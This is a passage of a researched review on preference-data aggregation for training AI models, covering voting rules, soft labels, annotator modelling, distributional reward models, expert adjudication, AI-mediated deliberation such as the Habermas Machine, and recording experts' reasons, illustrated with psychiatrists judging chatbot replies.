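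Asking the same person twice reveals the firm camps. The gap between the first two columns is 48 points for firm camps and zero for unsure judges, and Saravanan and colleagues show that it always equals half the variance in annotators' leanings. Offering a "no preference" option reveals the ties. Neither change is enough alone, because repeated votes can't distinguish a wavering judge from an indifferent one, and adding only a "no preference" option leaves it unclear whether judges are split into two camps or wavering.

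The distinction matters because the best action depends on the population. Averaging makes sense for unsure judges and personalisation for camps with firm views, while a high rate of hidden ties is a reason to ask for more information or leave the pair out. The repeated items that help to detect inconsistent annotators would therefore also help to tell these populations apart, without further annotation.

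Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data, with 512 single votes per question and up to 64 repeats. Preference datasets rarely have more than five votes per pair. With so few votes, a developer could average over a whole category, such as all messages from distressed users, to learn whether firm camps are common there, but could not tell whether a single pair has them. The proof also assumes that a second vote depends only on the annotator's stable leaning, so someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more certain than they are.

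In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence from Malaysia on how many stored preferences are really ties. They chose Malaysia because its communities often bring different histories and norms to the same question. For instance, a model asked for the year of the country's independence could answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore.

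In a study by Chua and colleagues, 20 participants judged AI-written responses to 107 prompts based on topics from Malaysian online discussions. Each prompt had three responses, and three participants judged each set, accepting any number of them. On 85 prompts, or 79 per cent, at least two responses won majority support. For a prompt about using Bahasa Melayu in a private company, all three judges accepted a pragmatic reply about corporate life, and two also accepted a reply about the tension between national identity and workplace norms. A rule that keeps only one winner would discard the second reply. Chua and colleagues call such replies a "hidden consensus", although the participants never discussed them and two votes out of three are only a majority.

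The 79 per cent figure is weaker evidence of distinct cultural viewpoints than it appears. Participants marked 625 of the 963 responses (65 per cent) acceptable. If each judgement had independently had a 65 per cent chance of being "acceptable", about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. Under a stricter test, 21.5 per cent of prompts had at least two responses that all three judges accepted, compared with about 18 per cent expected if judgements were independent.

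The study also didn't train a reward model, which would probably give a second acceptable reply a slightly lower score instead of deleting it. On 44 of the prompts, responses tied for first place, so the winner depended on how the researchers broke ties. The study does show that these participants often found several replies good enough. Chua and colleagues point out that a forced choice would have produced a winner anyway, and the dataset would have recorded it as a preference.

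### How pooled votes rank responses

Pooling can also change which response comes first. For example, three of five experts might rank response A first, B second and C third, while the other two rank B first, C second and A third.

| Comparison | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 3 to 2 for A |
| A against C | 3 to 2 for A |
| B against C | 5 to 0 for B |

A beats both B and C head to head, which makes it the Condorcet winner. But A gets 6 votes in total, B gets 7 and C gets 2. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 15 votes gives C a reward of 0, A about 1.24 and B about 1.55. It therefore predicts that 58 per cent of experts would choose B over A, although only 40 per cent did.

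This happens because the best fit makes each reply's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. If every pair appears equally often, the reply with the most wins gets the highest reward. B has the most wins because its unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks options by their total wins over all the others. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that the Bradley–Terry model follows this rule whenever the data contain hidden context. Hidden context is anything that affects a label but that the reward model does not receive as input, such as the annotator's identity or the criterion the annotator had in mind. In the case of the five experts, the hidden context is which group cast each vote.

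The theorem assumes unlimited votes on pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to assign any value to any response. Real datasets meet these conditions only roughly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), crediting Dai and Fleisig, adds that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce a vast range of outputs and changes as new data arrive. The Borda count is therefore an idealised description of what a reward model does with conflicting votes.

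B may be the safer reply to send, because every expert ranks it first or second, while two of them rank A last. But the developer never chose the rule that puts B first, and its result depends on which other replies are in the dataset. Without C, A beats B by 3 to 2. Adding C moves B ahead of A, even though every expert prefers B to C. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) works through a similar reversal for DPO, in which adding a third response changes the order of the first two, even though neither of two equal groups likes the third best.

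The rule also rewards tactical voting, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If A's three supporters falsely rank C above B, B falls to 4 wins, C rises to 5 and A comes first with 6. Anonymous crowd workers have little reason to try this, but a small panel of experts who know each other's views might.

Votes also don't measure how much is at stake for each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from their feedback. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme for low-income students. Training therefore removes this information, even though it matters far more to the minority than to the majority. The team proves that no algorithm can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has. The Bradley–Terry ranking does match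 the average benefit if hidden context scatters people's valuations of every response in the same way, but it goes wrong when some responses are much more divisive than others.

### What soft labels preserve

With a soft label, where p is the share of annotators who chose A, training minimises

−[p log σ(Δ) + (1 − p) log σ(−Δ)], where Δ = r_A − r_B

For the five experts' votes on A and B, p is 0.6. Training on the five votes separately would give three terms of −log σ(Δ) and two of −log σ(−Δ). Divide their sum by five and the result is the soft-label loss. The two methods are therefore identical, provided that each pair counts equally. (If some pairs have more votes than others, separate votes give those pairs more weight.)

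A soft label thus records the size of a split but not who was on each side, which limits what a single reward model can learn. The experts' soft labels are 0.6 for A over B, 0.6 for A over C and 1 for B over C. The first two imply that B and C should have equal rewards, because A leads each by the same margin. The third implies that B's reward should be far higher than C's. No set of three rewards fits all three labels, and the best compromise gives the same ranking as before, with B on top.

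Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on MultiPref, first with majority labels and then with every vote. Using every vote made the model less confident. On pairs where annotators agreed, its average probability for the preferred reply fell from 0.79 to 0.67. But it did not get better at recognising disputed pairs. The team measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a model is less certain about a randomly chosen disputed pair than about a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing would score 0.5, while the model scored 0.458 with majority labels and 0.438 with every vote. A likely reason is that a small reward gap can mean either that the replies are evenly matched or that annotators are firmly split.

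In *FGD-Align*, Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) use the soft-label loss in DPO. They turn each judgement into a range, so "A is slightly better" becomes 0.6 to 0.8. They then combine these ranges across annotators and across criteria such as helpfulness and truthfulness, giving more weight to criteria with more agreement. The result replaces p in the formula. When a pair's value is near 0.5, the model learns to favour neither reply. In the team's tests, it stayed closer to even odds on disputed pairs than a model trained with ordinary DPO.

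However, the method gives minorities less weight than a plain vote share would. It sorts annotators by how close they are to the group and gives the most weight to those in the middle of that order. With the settings in the paper, a lone dissenter among three annotators, such as the psychiatrist who chose B, would get about 15 per cent of the weight instead of a third.

### Keeping track of who holds which view

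Developers can preserve more of the disagreement by modelling each annotator. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes classifiers that share one representation of the text but make a separate prediction for each annotator. On seven tasks, these performed as well as or better than classifiers trained on merged labels. The spread of their predictions also tracked real disagreement better than standard measures of uncertainty did. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports a version that needs fewer resources because it groups annotators who tend to agree and models each group. This version outperformed both majority voting and separate models for each annotator. These were all classification tasks. The methods also work only if the dataset records who gave each label, which most public preference datasets do not.

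In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) add a decision procedure. They argue that a forecast such as "40 per cent will call this comment toxic" leaves out who those people are and why they object. Their system learns to predict how each annotator would label a new comment. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, for example six women and six men divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system draws annotators who match that make-up, predicts their votes, repeats the draw many times and reports a typical verdict. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

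Eighteen moderators of online communities used the system to compose juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset would have supplied by default, and the verdict changed on 14 per cent of comments. No juror reads the new comment, so the verdict depends on predictions of how each juror would rate it. These predictions were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a model trained on merged labels. A developer could similarly compose a jury of psychiatrists with different outlooks and see whether replacing one of them changes the verdict on the reply to the sleepless user.

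#### Distributions over rewards

Other methods work without annotators' identities by replacing the single reward with a distribution. Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced one such method, distributional preference learning. In one version, the reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's reward. A high variance suggests that people disagree about the response or judged it by different criteria.

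They tested this on a dataset for which Anthropic had asked annotators to choose the more helpful reply in one half and the less harmful reply in the other. The researchers hid which half each pair came from. The text explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness half and 77% for the harmlessness half, but only 53% for the two together. The drop showed that the combined data contained more than one standard.

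The team also looked at jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply to the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A distributional model did so for 32 per cent when the researchers ranked replies by average reward, but for only 13 per cent when they ranked them by the low end of each reply's reward range. This change did not affect how well the model judged helpfulness. A harmful reply may please annotators who look for helpfulness, but the low end of its range is poor because others reject it.

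Zhang and colleagues refined the idea by training on ties and on both the direction and strength of each preference. Their mean-and-variance model picked the preferred reply about as accurately as a Bradley–Terry model and raised the AUROC for identifying disputed pairs to 0.615 on MultiPref. A version that predicts the distribution of annotators' 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Both did better than chance but would still misjudge many pairs.

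Variance shows that a reply is divisive, but not which views divide people. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) instead learns several weighted reward functions. For every pair of replies, the total weight of the functions that prefer one reply must equal the share of annotators who prefer it. Two functions are enough for the five experts. One has a weight of 0.6 and ranks the replies A, B, C, and the other has a weight of 0.4 and ranks them B, C, A. They reproduce all three splits exactly, which no single reward can do.

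In general, the number of functions needed depends on the accuracy the developer wants, not on the number of annotators. But many sets of functions fit the same anonymous votes. If 60 per cent of annotators like disclaimers and 60 per cent like short replies, the two majorities may be the same people or may overlap only by chance, and a developer can't tell which from separate votes on each feature. A developer therefore can't present one learned function as the view of a real group. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove the functions furthest from the population with a limited loss of accuracy. This guards against extreme views, although somebody has to decide when a minority is extreme.

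### When the model must give one answer

A developer who stores the five experts' rankings can reduce them to a majority winner at any time, but one who stores only the winner can't rebuild the rankings. The rankings are therefore worth keeping even though, as a defender of the single label can point out, the sleepless user will receive one message either way. Keeping them also lets the developer choose the voting rule deliberately, which matters because these rankings favour A under majority rule and B under the Borda count.

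Xu and colleagues compare keeping disagreement in the data to how a divided court works. The court issues one binding ruling but publishes the dissenting opinions for use in later cases. A preference dataset could likewise store the label to be used along with the votes against it.

Some products can also give more than one answer. Halpern and colleagues suggest three ways to use a set of reward functions, where each function produces its own version of the model. The system can collect the versions' replies and either show several or merge them into one. It can use the version that fits a user's stated preference. Or it can choose a version at random, in proportion to the weights, so that answers stay varied across many conversations.

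Choosing a reply at random suits story-writing but would be hard to defend in a crisis, where a third of distressed users would get reply B by chance. A list of options might burden someone who hasn't slept for three days. Merging the replies looks better here, because one message could acknowledge the exhaustion, ask about the last three days and include the crisis line. The psychiatrists might still object to the merged reply once they read it.

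Knowing that annotators disagree can also improve a single answer, for instance by prompting the model to ask what an unclear request means. Current evaluation methods may penalise models for asking. When Zhang and colleagues had a language model score replies to underspecified prompts, replies that asked for clarification averaged 6.94 out of 10, against 8.48 for replies that covered several readings. On MultiPref, the AI judge picked a winner on 74 per cent of pairs where annotators disagreed, almost the same rate as on pairs where they agreed.

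The stronger form of the objection is that, on a fixed budget, buying five votes per pair leaves a fifth as many pairs, and on the large share that are uncontroversial the extra votes mostly confirm the first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a distributional reward model could find disputed pairs more cheaply than buying several labels for every pair. A developer could collect several votes on a sample, train such a model and then pay for more votes only where it predicts a split. With an AUROC of around 0.6, the model would miss many of the pairs that most needed extra votes.

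## The case for consensus reached by discussion

The three psychiatrists in the example voted without hearing one another, so the dataset holds their first reactions, whether a developer merges the votes or keeps them all. One psychiatrist may not know that the app already tells users they are talking to an AI. Another may not have considered that a user given little more than a phone number could leave. Supporters of deliberation argue that discussion would bring out such facts and considerations, expose any misreading of the task, and show which disagreements remain once everyone has heard the arguments. They regard the judgements people hold at that point as a better target for training.

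The argument for discussion comes mostly from democratic theory. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, write that deliberation transforms disagreement rather than suppressing it. People who have to justify their views to others learn facts, notice concerns they had overlooked and become more willing to accept outcomes they didn't want. Their evidence comes from citizens discussing public policy, so it applies to preference labels only by analogy. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Wikibench*, make a similar case for labels. Most methods deal with disagreement after the labels are collected, by majority vote or by modelling each annotator, although a brief discussion might have shown that the annotators agreed more than their labels suggested. Discussion doesn't necessarily make judgements more accurate, since it can also lead a group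 into error.

### What counts as a consensus

Aggregation applies a rule to fixed votes, so majority rule always turns the psychiatrists' votes into "A". Deliberation lets the psychiatrists change their votes. The three might all choose A, favor B two to one, agree on a reply that neither A nor B contained, or keep their original votes.

If three psychiatrists discuss two replies and then vote two to one, the result is a majority decision. It becomes a consensus if the outvoted psychiatrist accepts it, even if she still prefers the other reply. A unanimous vote without discussion is not a consensus, because the three may have chosen the same reply for incompatible reasons.

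The phrase "deliberative alignment" has two unrelated meanings. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, use it for systems that collect people's considered judgements through deliberation and steer institutions or AI with them. OpenAI later gave the same name to a training method in which a model learns to reason through written safety rules before it answers. OpenAI's method does not require any discussion among people.

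### Medical adjudication and Delphi rounds

Doctors have used discussion to settle labels for some time, notably for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that specialists grade from photographs of the retina. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018) describes one procedure for producing the reference grades against which the researchers judged a model and human graders:

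1. Retinal specialists grade the same image independently, with the same instructions and software.
2. If their grades differ, they take turns revising them. Each sees their own previous grade, the other specialist's grade and any comments that either has left.
3. They stop when they agree.
4. If they still disagree after each has graded the image three times in this way, a separate senior specialist decides alone.

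The dataset's reference labels include both consensus grades from step 3 and one person's rulings from step 4. A developer who copied the procedure would benefit from recording which step produced each label. The researchers also saved time by not adjudicating differences between "no disease" and "mild disease", which would not have changed whether a patient needed a referral.

Discussion can reveal that graders have been answering different questions. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), a panel of three retinal specialists graded images for diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A patient needed a referral if certain deposits lay within one disc diameter of the centre (the disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye). Some specialists had been using two disc diameters. The discrepancy came to light during adjudication, and the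 panel resolved it and reassessed every image it might have affected. Checking each specialist's consistency would not have exposed the problem, and a majority vote would have mixed the two rules depending on who was on the panel.

Adjudication also changed retinopathy severity grades compared with a majority vote of the same panel, more often raising them than lowering them. This may be because a specialist who spots a small haemorrhage can point it out to colleagues who missed it, whereas under majority rule they would outvote her.

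The amount of discussion depends on what triggers it. In *MAPLES-DR* (2024), three retinologists graded 198 images and deliberated only when all three gave different grades, which happened for five retinopathy grades and 12 macular edema grades. Otherwise, two matching grades were enough. This rule takes little of the experts' time, but it wouldn't work for preference labels. Three people choosing between A and B can never give three different answers, so an outvoted expert would never get to explain her choice.

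The Delphi method replaces conversation with questionnaires. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed it in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts, and medical groups now often use it to write guidelines. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons without names, and the experts answer again. The rounds end when agreement passes a threshold set in advance or when the answers stop changing.

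For the psychiatrists, the second questionnaire might report that two colleagues preferred A and one preferred B, and list the case for each. Anonymity makes it easier to change one's mind and stops the most senior psychiatrist's opinion from carrying extra weight, but it also means nobody can ask a colleague what she meant. The threshold for agreement also needs care, because a panel that stops at 80 per cent has a large majority, but the remaining 20 per cent may not accept the result.

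### Judging by argument on Wikipedia

Wikipedia has run discussions of this kind in public for years. *Did I Say Something Wrong?* (Ruster, 2016) studies its deletion debates, in which editors decide whether to remove an article, for instance because its subject is irrelevant or its information is wrong. Editors recommend keeping or deleting the article and say why. An experienced editor then weighs the arguments in light of Wikipedia's policies and closes the debate.

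Suppose six editors want to delete an article on a little-known chemist because they have never heard of her, and two want to keep it because they have found long profiles of her in national newspapers. A vote would delete the article, but someone judging the arguments would probably keep it, because the policies require independent coverage, not that editors have heard of the subject. The six may also change their minds once they see the profiles. The weakness of this approach is that the outcome depends on whoever closes the debate, and that person can mistake their own opinion for the stronger argument.

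The debates leave a written record of positions and reasons that could serve as training data, but they also contain personal attacks. Ruster used records of blocked users to build classifiers that separate disruptive posts from constructive ones. They worked only moderately well, so cleaning the debates automatically would be difficult.

#### Wikibench

Kuo and colleagues built Wikibench to bring Wikipedia's habits to data labelling. Editors use it to create test data for the AI tools that flag damaging edits. An editor who is already checking a change to an article labels it as damaging or not and as made in good or bad faith, gives a confidence level, and can add a note. The first editor's label becomes the shared "primary label". If a later editor's label differs from it, the software invites that editor to discuss the case. Anyone can change the primary label, and the software then notifies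 earlier labellers. Each editor's own label stays in the record, and only that editor can revise it.

The software never sets the primary label by majority vote, in line with Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion". A record can therefore contain a shared verdict, the individual views behind it and the reasons given in discussion.

In a one-week field study, 12 editors labelled 757 edits and rated their confidence. When editors disagreed with low confidence, the edit was probably ambiguous, but when they disagreed with high confidence, they were more likely to hold different views. One edit had split a link in two. Some editors called this damaging because it broke a style guideline, while others replied that it read better and that the guideline wasn't mandatory. Saravanan and colleagues proved that anonymous single votes can't distinguish unsure judges from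 groups with firm opposing views. Confidence ratings are an easy-to-collect extra clue, although people may misjudge their own certainty.

Only 57 per cent of the edits received labels from at least two people, so not every primary label came out of a discussion. For the other 43 per cent, the "consensus" was presumably the first editor's initial reaction.

The Wikibench team compared its labels on 90 edits with those from an older system, in which one editor labelled each edit alone. The two systems gave different labels on 33 of the edits. Five other editors then labelled those 33 from scratch through Wikipedia's ordinary process of discussion, and their labels tended to match Wikibench's. Since both labels have only two possible values, the new group had to match one system or the other on every disputed label. The result therefore shows that labels from one group's discussion predict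 another group's better than a lone editor's labels do, but it doesn't show that either group was right.

The choice of labels also changed which AI tool looked better. An older model, ORES, had an AUROC of 0.84 on the Wikibench data, compared with 0.79 for Revert-Risk, its intended replacement. The developers of Revert-Risk had found that their model did better than ORES when the labels came from which edits people had later undone. Such an edit history is a poor record of considered judgement. In one case, a vandal kept undoing an editor's repair, so the history marked the repair as the bad edit.

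### Writing a statement the whole group will accept

In the protocols described so far, participants choose from a fixed list of labels. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) is an early demonstration in which a language model instead writes a position that a group might agree on.

The researchers began with 152 handwritten questions on British public policy, such as whether to lower the speed limit. They used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to generate thousands more and removed those likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers. Across training and testing, 3,211 people in the UK took part, in groups of four or five. Each person wrote a short opinion. The model drafted candidate statements from the group's opinions, and participants rated each statement they saw from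 1 to 7, both for how much they agreed with it and for its quality.

The team fine-tuned the drafting model on statements with an average quality rating of at least 6. They left agreement ratings out of this step so that the model would keep drafting a variety of positions. Instead, they used the agreement ratings to train a reward model that reads a question, one person's opinion and a statement, and predicts how strongly that person would agree with the statement. A single reward model covers all participants, and its predictions depend on the opinion it is given.

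Its training data were ordinary preference pairs. Participants rated six statements, which makes 15 pairs. Someone who rated them 6, 6, 5, 3, 3 and 2 would contribute 13, because two pairs are ties. Unlike in a standard preference dataset, the person's opinion is part of the input, so two people can prefer opposite statements without contradicting each other in the data.

A social welfare function then combines the predictions for a group into one score. Bakker and colleagues used a family of functions in which uᵢ is the predicted agreement of person i, n is the number of people and α sets how much inequality counts against a statement:

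W = [(1/n) × Σ uᵢ^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

At α = 0 this is the plain average. At α = 1, where the formula has to be replaced by its limit, it is the geometric mean. As α grows without limit, only the least satisfied person counts. Here is how the choice could matter for a group of three:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Average | Geometric mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement S | 6 | 6 | 2 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 2 |
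| Statement T | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4.33 | 4.31 | 4 |

The average selects S, which two people like very much and one dislikes. The other two rules select T, which nobody loves.

In the main tests, the model drafted 16 statements and returned the one with the highest predicted average. Groups preferred its statements to those of prompted models without fine-tuning more than 70 per cent of the time. Adding the selection step to the fine-tuned model produced a smaller but statistically reliable gain. Participants also compared the statements with opinions written by others in their group. The best-rated statement beat the best-rated opinion 65 per cent of the time, although the people who wrote the opinions hadn't been trying to please everyone.

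About half of the rounds began with people on both sides of the question. In 41 per cent of those rounds, the model produced at least one statement that every member of the group agreed with at least somewhat. The statements also reflected the opinions of the particular people in the group. When the team secretly left out someone's opinion, that person's agreement was 0.47 points lower than that of people whose opinions were included, though quality ratings hardly differed.

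Changing α to switch between welfare functions made no reliable difference to average agreement or to the agreement of the least satisfied person, which is disappointing for anyone who hoped to settle questions of fairness that way. Statements chosen for their average appeal had already raised the lowest rating. It may also be that 16 drafts from one model seldom differ as sharply as S and T.

Bakker and colleagues showed that a model can learn from preference labels to draft a statement that a divided group will endorse. Their procedure was not deliberation as defined here, because the participants did not answer one another and had no opportunity to revise their opinions in response to objections.

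### The Habermas Machine

Two years later, many of the same researchers added a round of criticism by participants. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Participants wrote opinions, ranked the model's draft statements and were shown the winning one. They then criticised it in writing, and the model produced revised drafts for them to rank. The participants communicated only through the model, as parties do when a mediator meets each of them in private.

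The team also replaced the welfare function with a ranked election, in which the reward model predicts how each person would rank the candidates and a voting rule picks the winner. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that averaging scores assumes one person's strength of feeling can be weighed against another's, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. The voting rule they mention, the Schulze method, prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote, as they can when votes are pooled, and elects any candidate that beats every other head to head. It would choose A for the five experts whose pooled votes put B first.

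To compare the system with people, the team recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. The mediators were trained and promised a bonus, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the model's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The paper's summary lists perceived fairness among the model's advantages. However, outside raters also judged whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly and included the minority view, and their ratings showed no statistical difference between the model and the mediators.

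The criticism round had a larger effect, with participants choosing the revised statement over the original in 64 to 68 per cent of final choices. They might have preferred it only because they had just worked on it, so in a further experiment everyone wrote critiques, but a model that hadn't seen the critiques wrote some of the new statements. Participants still ranked the statements that used their critiques higher.

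Group agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question, also rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person changing sides shifts the gap by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to about one person switching in every five groups. The share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent in the first of three samples. In a separate experiment, participants read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and group agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the process matters more than whether an AI runs it.

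People in the minority made up 29 per cent of divided groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones, while participants' own positions shifted on the whole towards the majority. A developer who kept only the final votes would therefore see less dissent than one who also kept the final statement.

The team repeated the experiment with 200 people chosen to match the UK population, in what they called a virtual citizens' assembly. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. Real citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts, but this one did not. The Habermas Machine doesn't check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs could receive a well-written statement of them.

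#### Objections and later work

One objection is that the system makes agreement the goal of discussion. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer in the 2024 paper that a statement can record a "settled disagreement", and that people may endorse it as a fair account of the discussion without sharing every view in it.

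A system rewarded for endorsement may also learn to produce statements with little content. All three psychiatrists would accept "respond with care and offer appropriate support", but that sentence doesn't help a model choose between A and B. Tessler and colleagues found the statements informative in groups of up to five, but warned in 2026 that larger groups might get short, bland ones. They propose splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then repeating the process with groups of tables. Participants could inspect the statement at each level, but the proposal still needs testing.

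They also point out that the simulated election is only as fair as its predictions. If the reward model is inaccurate for people who write in non-standard English, the votes it simulates for them will be wrong. Showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes would help, and would take little effort with a panel of three psychiatrists.

Other projects don't require a single statement. Pol.is, a platform on which people vote on each other's comments, groups participants by their votes and shows where the groups differ. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as mapping the disagreement instead of distilling it. It also notes that AI mediation saves time for the mediator but not for the participants, who must still read, write and come back. It explores having AI representatives do this for them. That might suit a busy psychiatrist, but if her representative changed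 its position, the developer couldn't be certain that she would have changed hers.

### What one discussion could yield for training

A developer can use a consensus in several ways. The simplest is to treat it as an ordinary label, as the eye researchers did with adjudicated grades. Bakker and colleagues instead used people's ratings of proposed statements to train a model that drafts more of them. A fuller record would allow both uses and some others. This is what one might contain if the three psychiatrists discussed the sleepless user's message:

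| Stage | Contents of the record |
|---|---|
| Private votes | Psychiatrist 1: A. Psychiatrist 2: B. Psychiatrist 3: A, with low confidence. |
| Arguments | 1: "B gives no crisis line." 2: "Someone who gets little more than a phone number will leave." 3: "The user has to know this isn't a professional." |
| New fact | The app always displays a notice that the user is talking to an AI. |
| Changes of mind | Psychiatrist 3 switches to B because of the notice. The others keep their votes. |
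| Final statement | "Acknowledge the exhaustion, ask about the last three days and give the crisis line in the same message." |
| New reply | The psychiatrists add the crisis line to B to make reply C. All three prefer C to A and to B. |
| Dissent | Psychiatrist 1 accepts C but would put the crisis line first. |

The original majority for A has become a majority for B, and the consensus is on neither. From this record, a developer could make:

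- two preference pairs with unanimous support, C over A and C over B;
- a soft label for A against B, which was two-thirds for A before the discussion and is one-third for A after it;
- a demonstration for fine-tuning, with the user's message as the prompt and C as the answer;
- a revision exercise, in which the model receives B and the objection to it and has to produce C;
- nine examples for a reward model like Bakker's, made by combining each psychiatrist's written view with her final choice on each of the three pairs;
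- a written rule for an AI judge, based on the final statement;
- a pair of examples showing that the third psychiatrist prefers A without the notice and B with it.

The last item is useful only if the model's input mentions the notice. Otherwise the notice is hidden context, and the two examples appear to contradict each other. Someone also has to decide which votes the soft label should reflect, because training on the votes from both before and after the discussion would average out to an even split, which the panel never had.

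The developer can't turn the dissent into a label yet, because nobody asked the other two psychiatrists whether the crisis line should come first. The developer would have to ask them or leave the question open.

All these examples come from one conversation, so counting them as independent evidence would overstate how much the developer knows. The developer should also keep them together when dividing the data into training and test sets, or the test will partly measure memorization. Reply C is also longer than B because it contains everything in B. If most discussions end with the experts adding something, a reward model could learn to score longer replies higher.

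*Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (Blair, Procaccia and Tambe, 2026) shows how quickly the number of such examples grows with the number of ratings. The paper uses 11 datasets from online deliberation platforms. Each triplet consists of a participant's own text, a statement the participant rated higher and one the participant rated lower. Someone who approves 40 statements and rejects 25 produces 1,000 triplets, and the 1,462 participants together produced 1.46 million.

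Blair and colleagues used these triplets to test whether text embeddings, which represent texts as points in space, place people near the statements they support. Standard embeddings do this only partly, because they reflect wording as well as opinion. For a participant who wrote "It should be legal", one model placed a near-copy saying "illegal" closer than a statement that expressed the same view in different words. A developer who used text similarity to guess how an absent psychiatrist would have voted could easily make the same mistake. The team improved the embeddings by training on synthetic examples of this kind. Where participants' votes on a topic were available, a simpler method worked even better. It left the embeddings unchanged and used the votes to learn which parts of them carry opinion, so records of real deliberation were useful for both training and testing.

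### Experts and members of the public

Experts have tried the parts of this process that end in a fixed label. Retinal specialists graded, commented, revised and settled on final grades, which researchers used to tune and test diagnostic models. The two tutoring experts in the study by He and colleagues also labelled separately before reaching joint decisions. The Wikibench editors fall somewhere between experts and non-experts, since they knew Wikipedia's rules well but some had been checking edits for only a few months. Their labels were used to evaluate AI tools.

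Exercises in drafting and revising a shared statement have mostly involved the public. Bakker's participants and most of Tessler's came from crowdsourcing platforms, and the citizens' assembly was a sample of the population. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* (Moats and Ganguly, 2025) reviews a programme in which OpenAI funded ten teams in 2023 to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about AI. Whether experts or the public should have the final say is partly a question of legitimacy, but the two groups have also worked on different tasks.

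None of these studies had experts discuss pairs of chatbot replies and then trained a chatbot on the result. The psychiatrists' record combines steps that have worked separately, and it's hard to predict how well they would work together. The retinal specialists could settle their dispute about macular edema by checking the protocol, which specified one disc diameter, but the psychiatrists have no protocol for whether a crisis line belongs at the beginning or end of a message.

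## The case for recording experts' reasons

The psychiatrists' imagined discussion was useful to a developer mainly because it recorded their arguments. Supporters of recording reasons want those arguments even without a discussion. They object even to unanimous labels, because two experts may choose the same response for incompatible reasons.

### One label, different reasons

The first psychiatrist chose reply A because it gives a crisis line, and the third because it tells the user that the chatbot isn't a professional. Suppose the user writes back, "I rang and they put me on hold." The first psychiatrist might want the chatbot to offer another number and keep urging the user to call. The third, whose disclaimer has already been given, might be happy for the chatbot to ask what happened. They both chose A but would train the chatbot to reply differently to this message.

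Doctors can also agree about a drug for different reasons. Labetalol lowers blood pressure in pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but it can narrow the airways of someone with asthma. One obstetrician may withhold it from a patient because she thinks asthma always rules it out, and another because the patient's asthma is badly controlled. They will disagree about a patient whose asthma is mild. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026) gave three language models such a case in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*. All three presented the drug as simply contraindicated, whereas the clinicians' marking scheme required them to weigh its benefits against the risk.

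A reward model can't recover an expert's reason for a preference from one label. Reply A contains a phone number and a disclaimer but doesn't ask about the last three days, and the label "A beat B" is equally good evidence for rewarding the phone number, the disclaimer or the lack of that question. More pairs would help separate these features only if the features vary independently.

When experts agree for different reasons, a small edit to the reply can be enough to break their agreement. The first psychiatrist preferred A only for its crisis line and the third only for its disclaimer, so removing either could give B the majority. If both had preferred A for the crisis line, the developer could have cut the disclaimer safely. Phan (2026) argues in *The Judgment Paradox* that agreement for different reasons is a stronger signal than agreement for the same reason, because separate lines of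 thought have reached one answer, but this example shows that it isn't always stronger. Recording the reasons lets developers see which changes to a reply would preserve the experts' verdict.

### Rationales, critiques and rubrics

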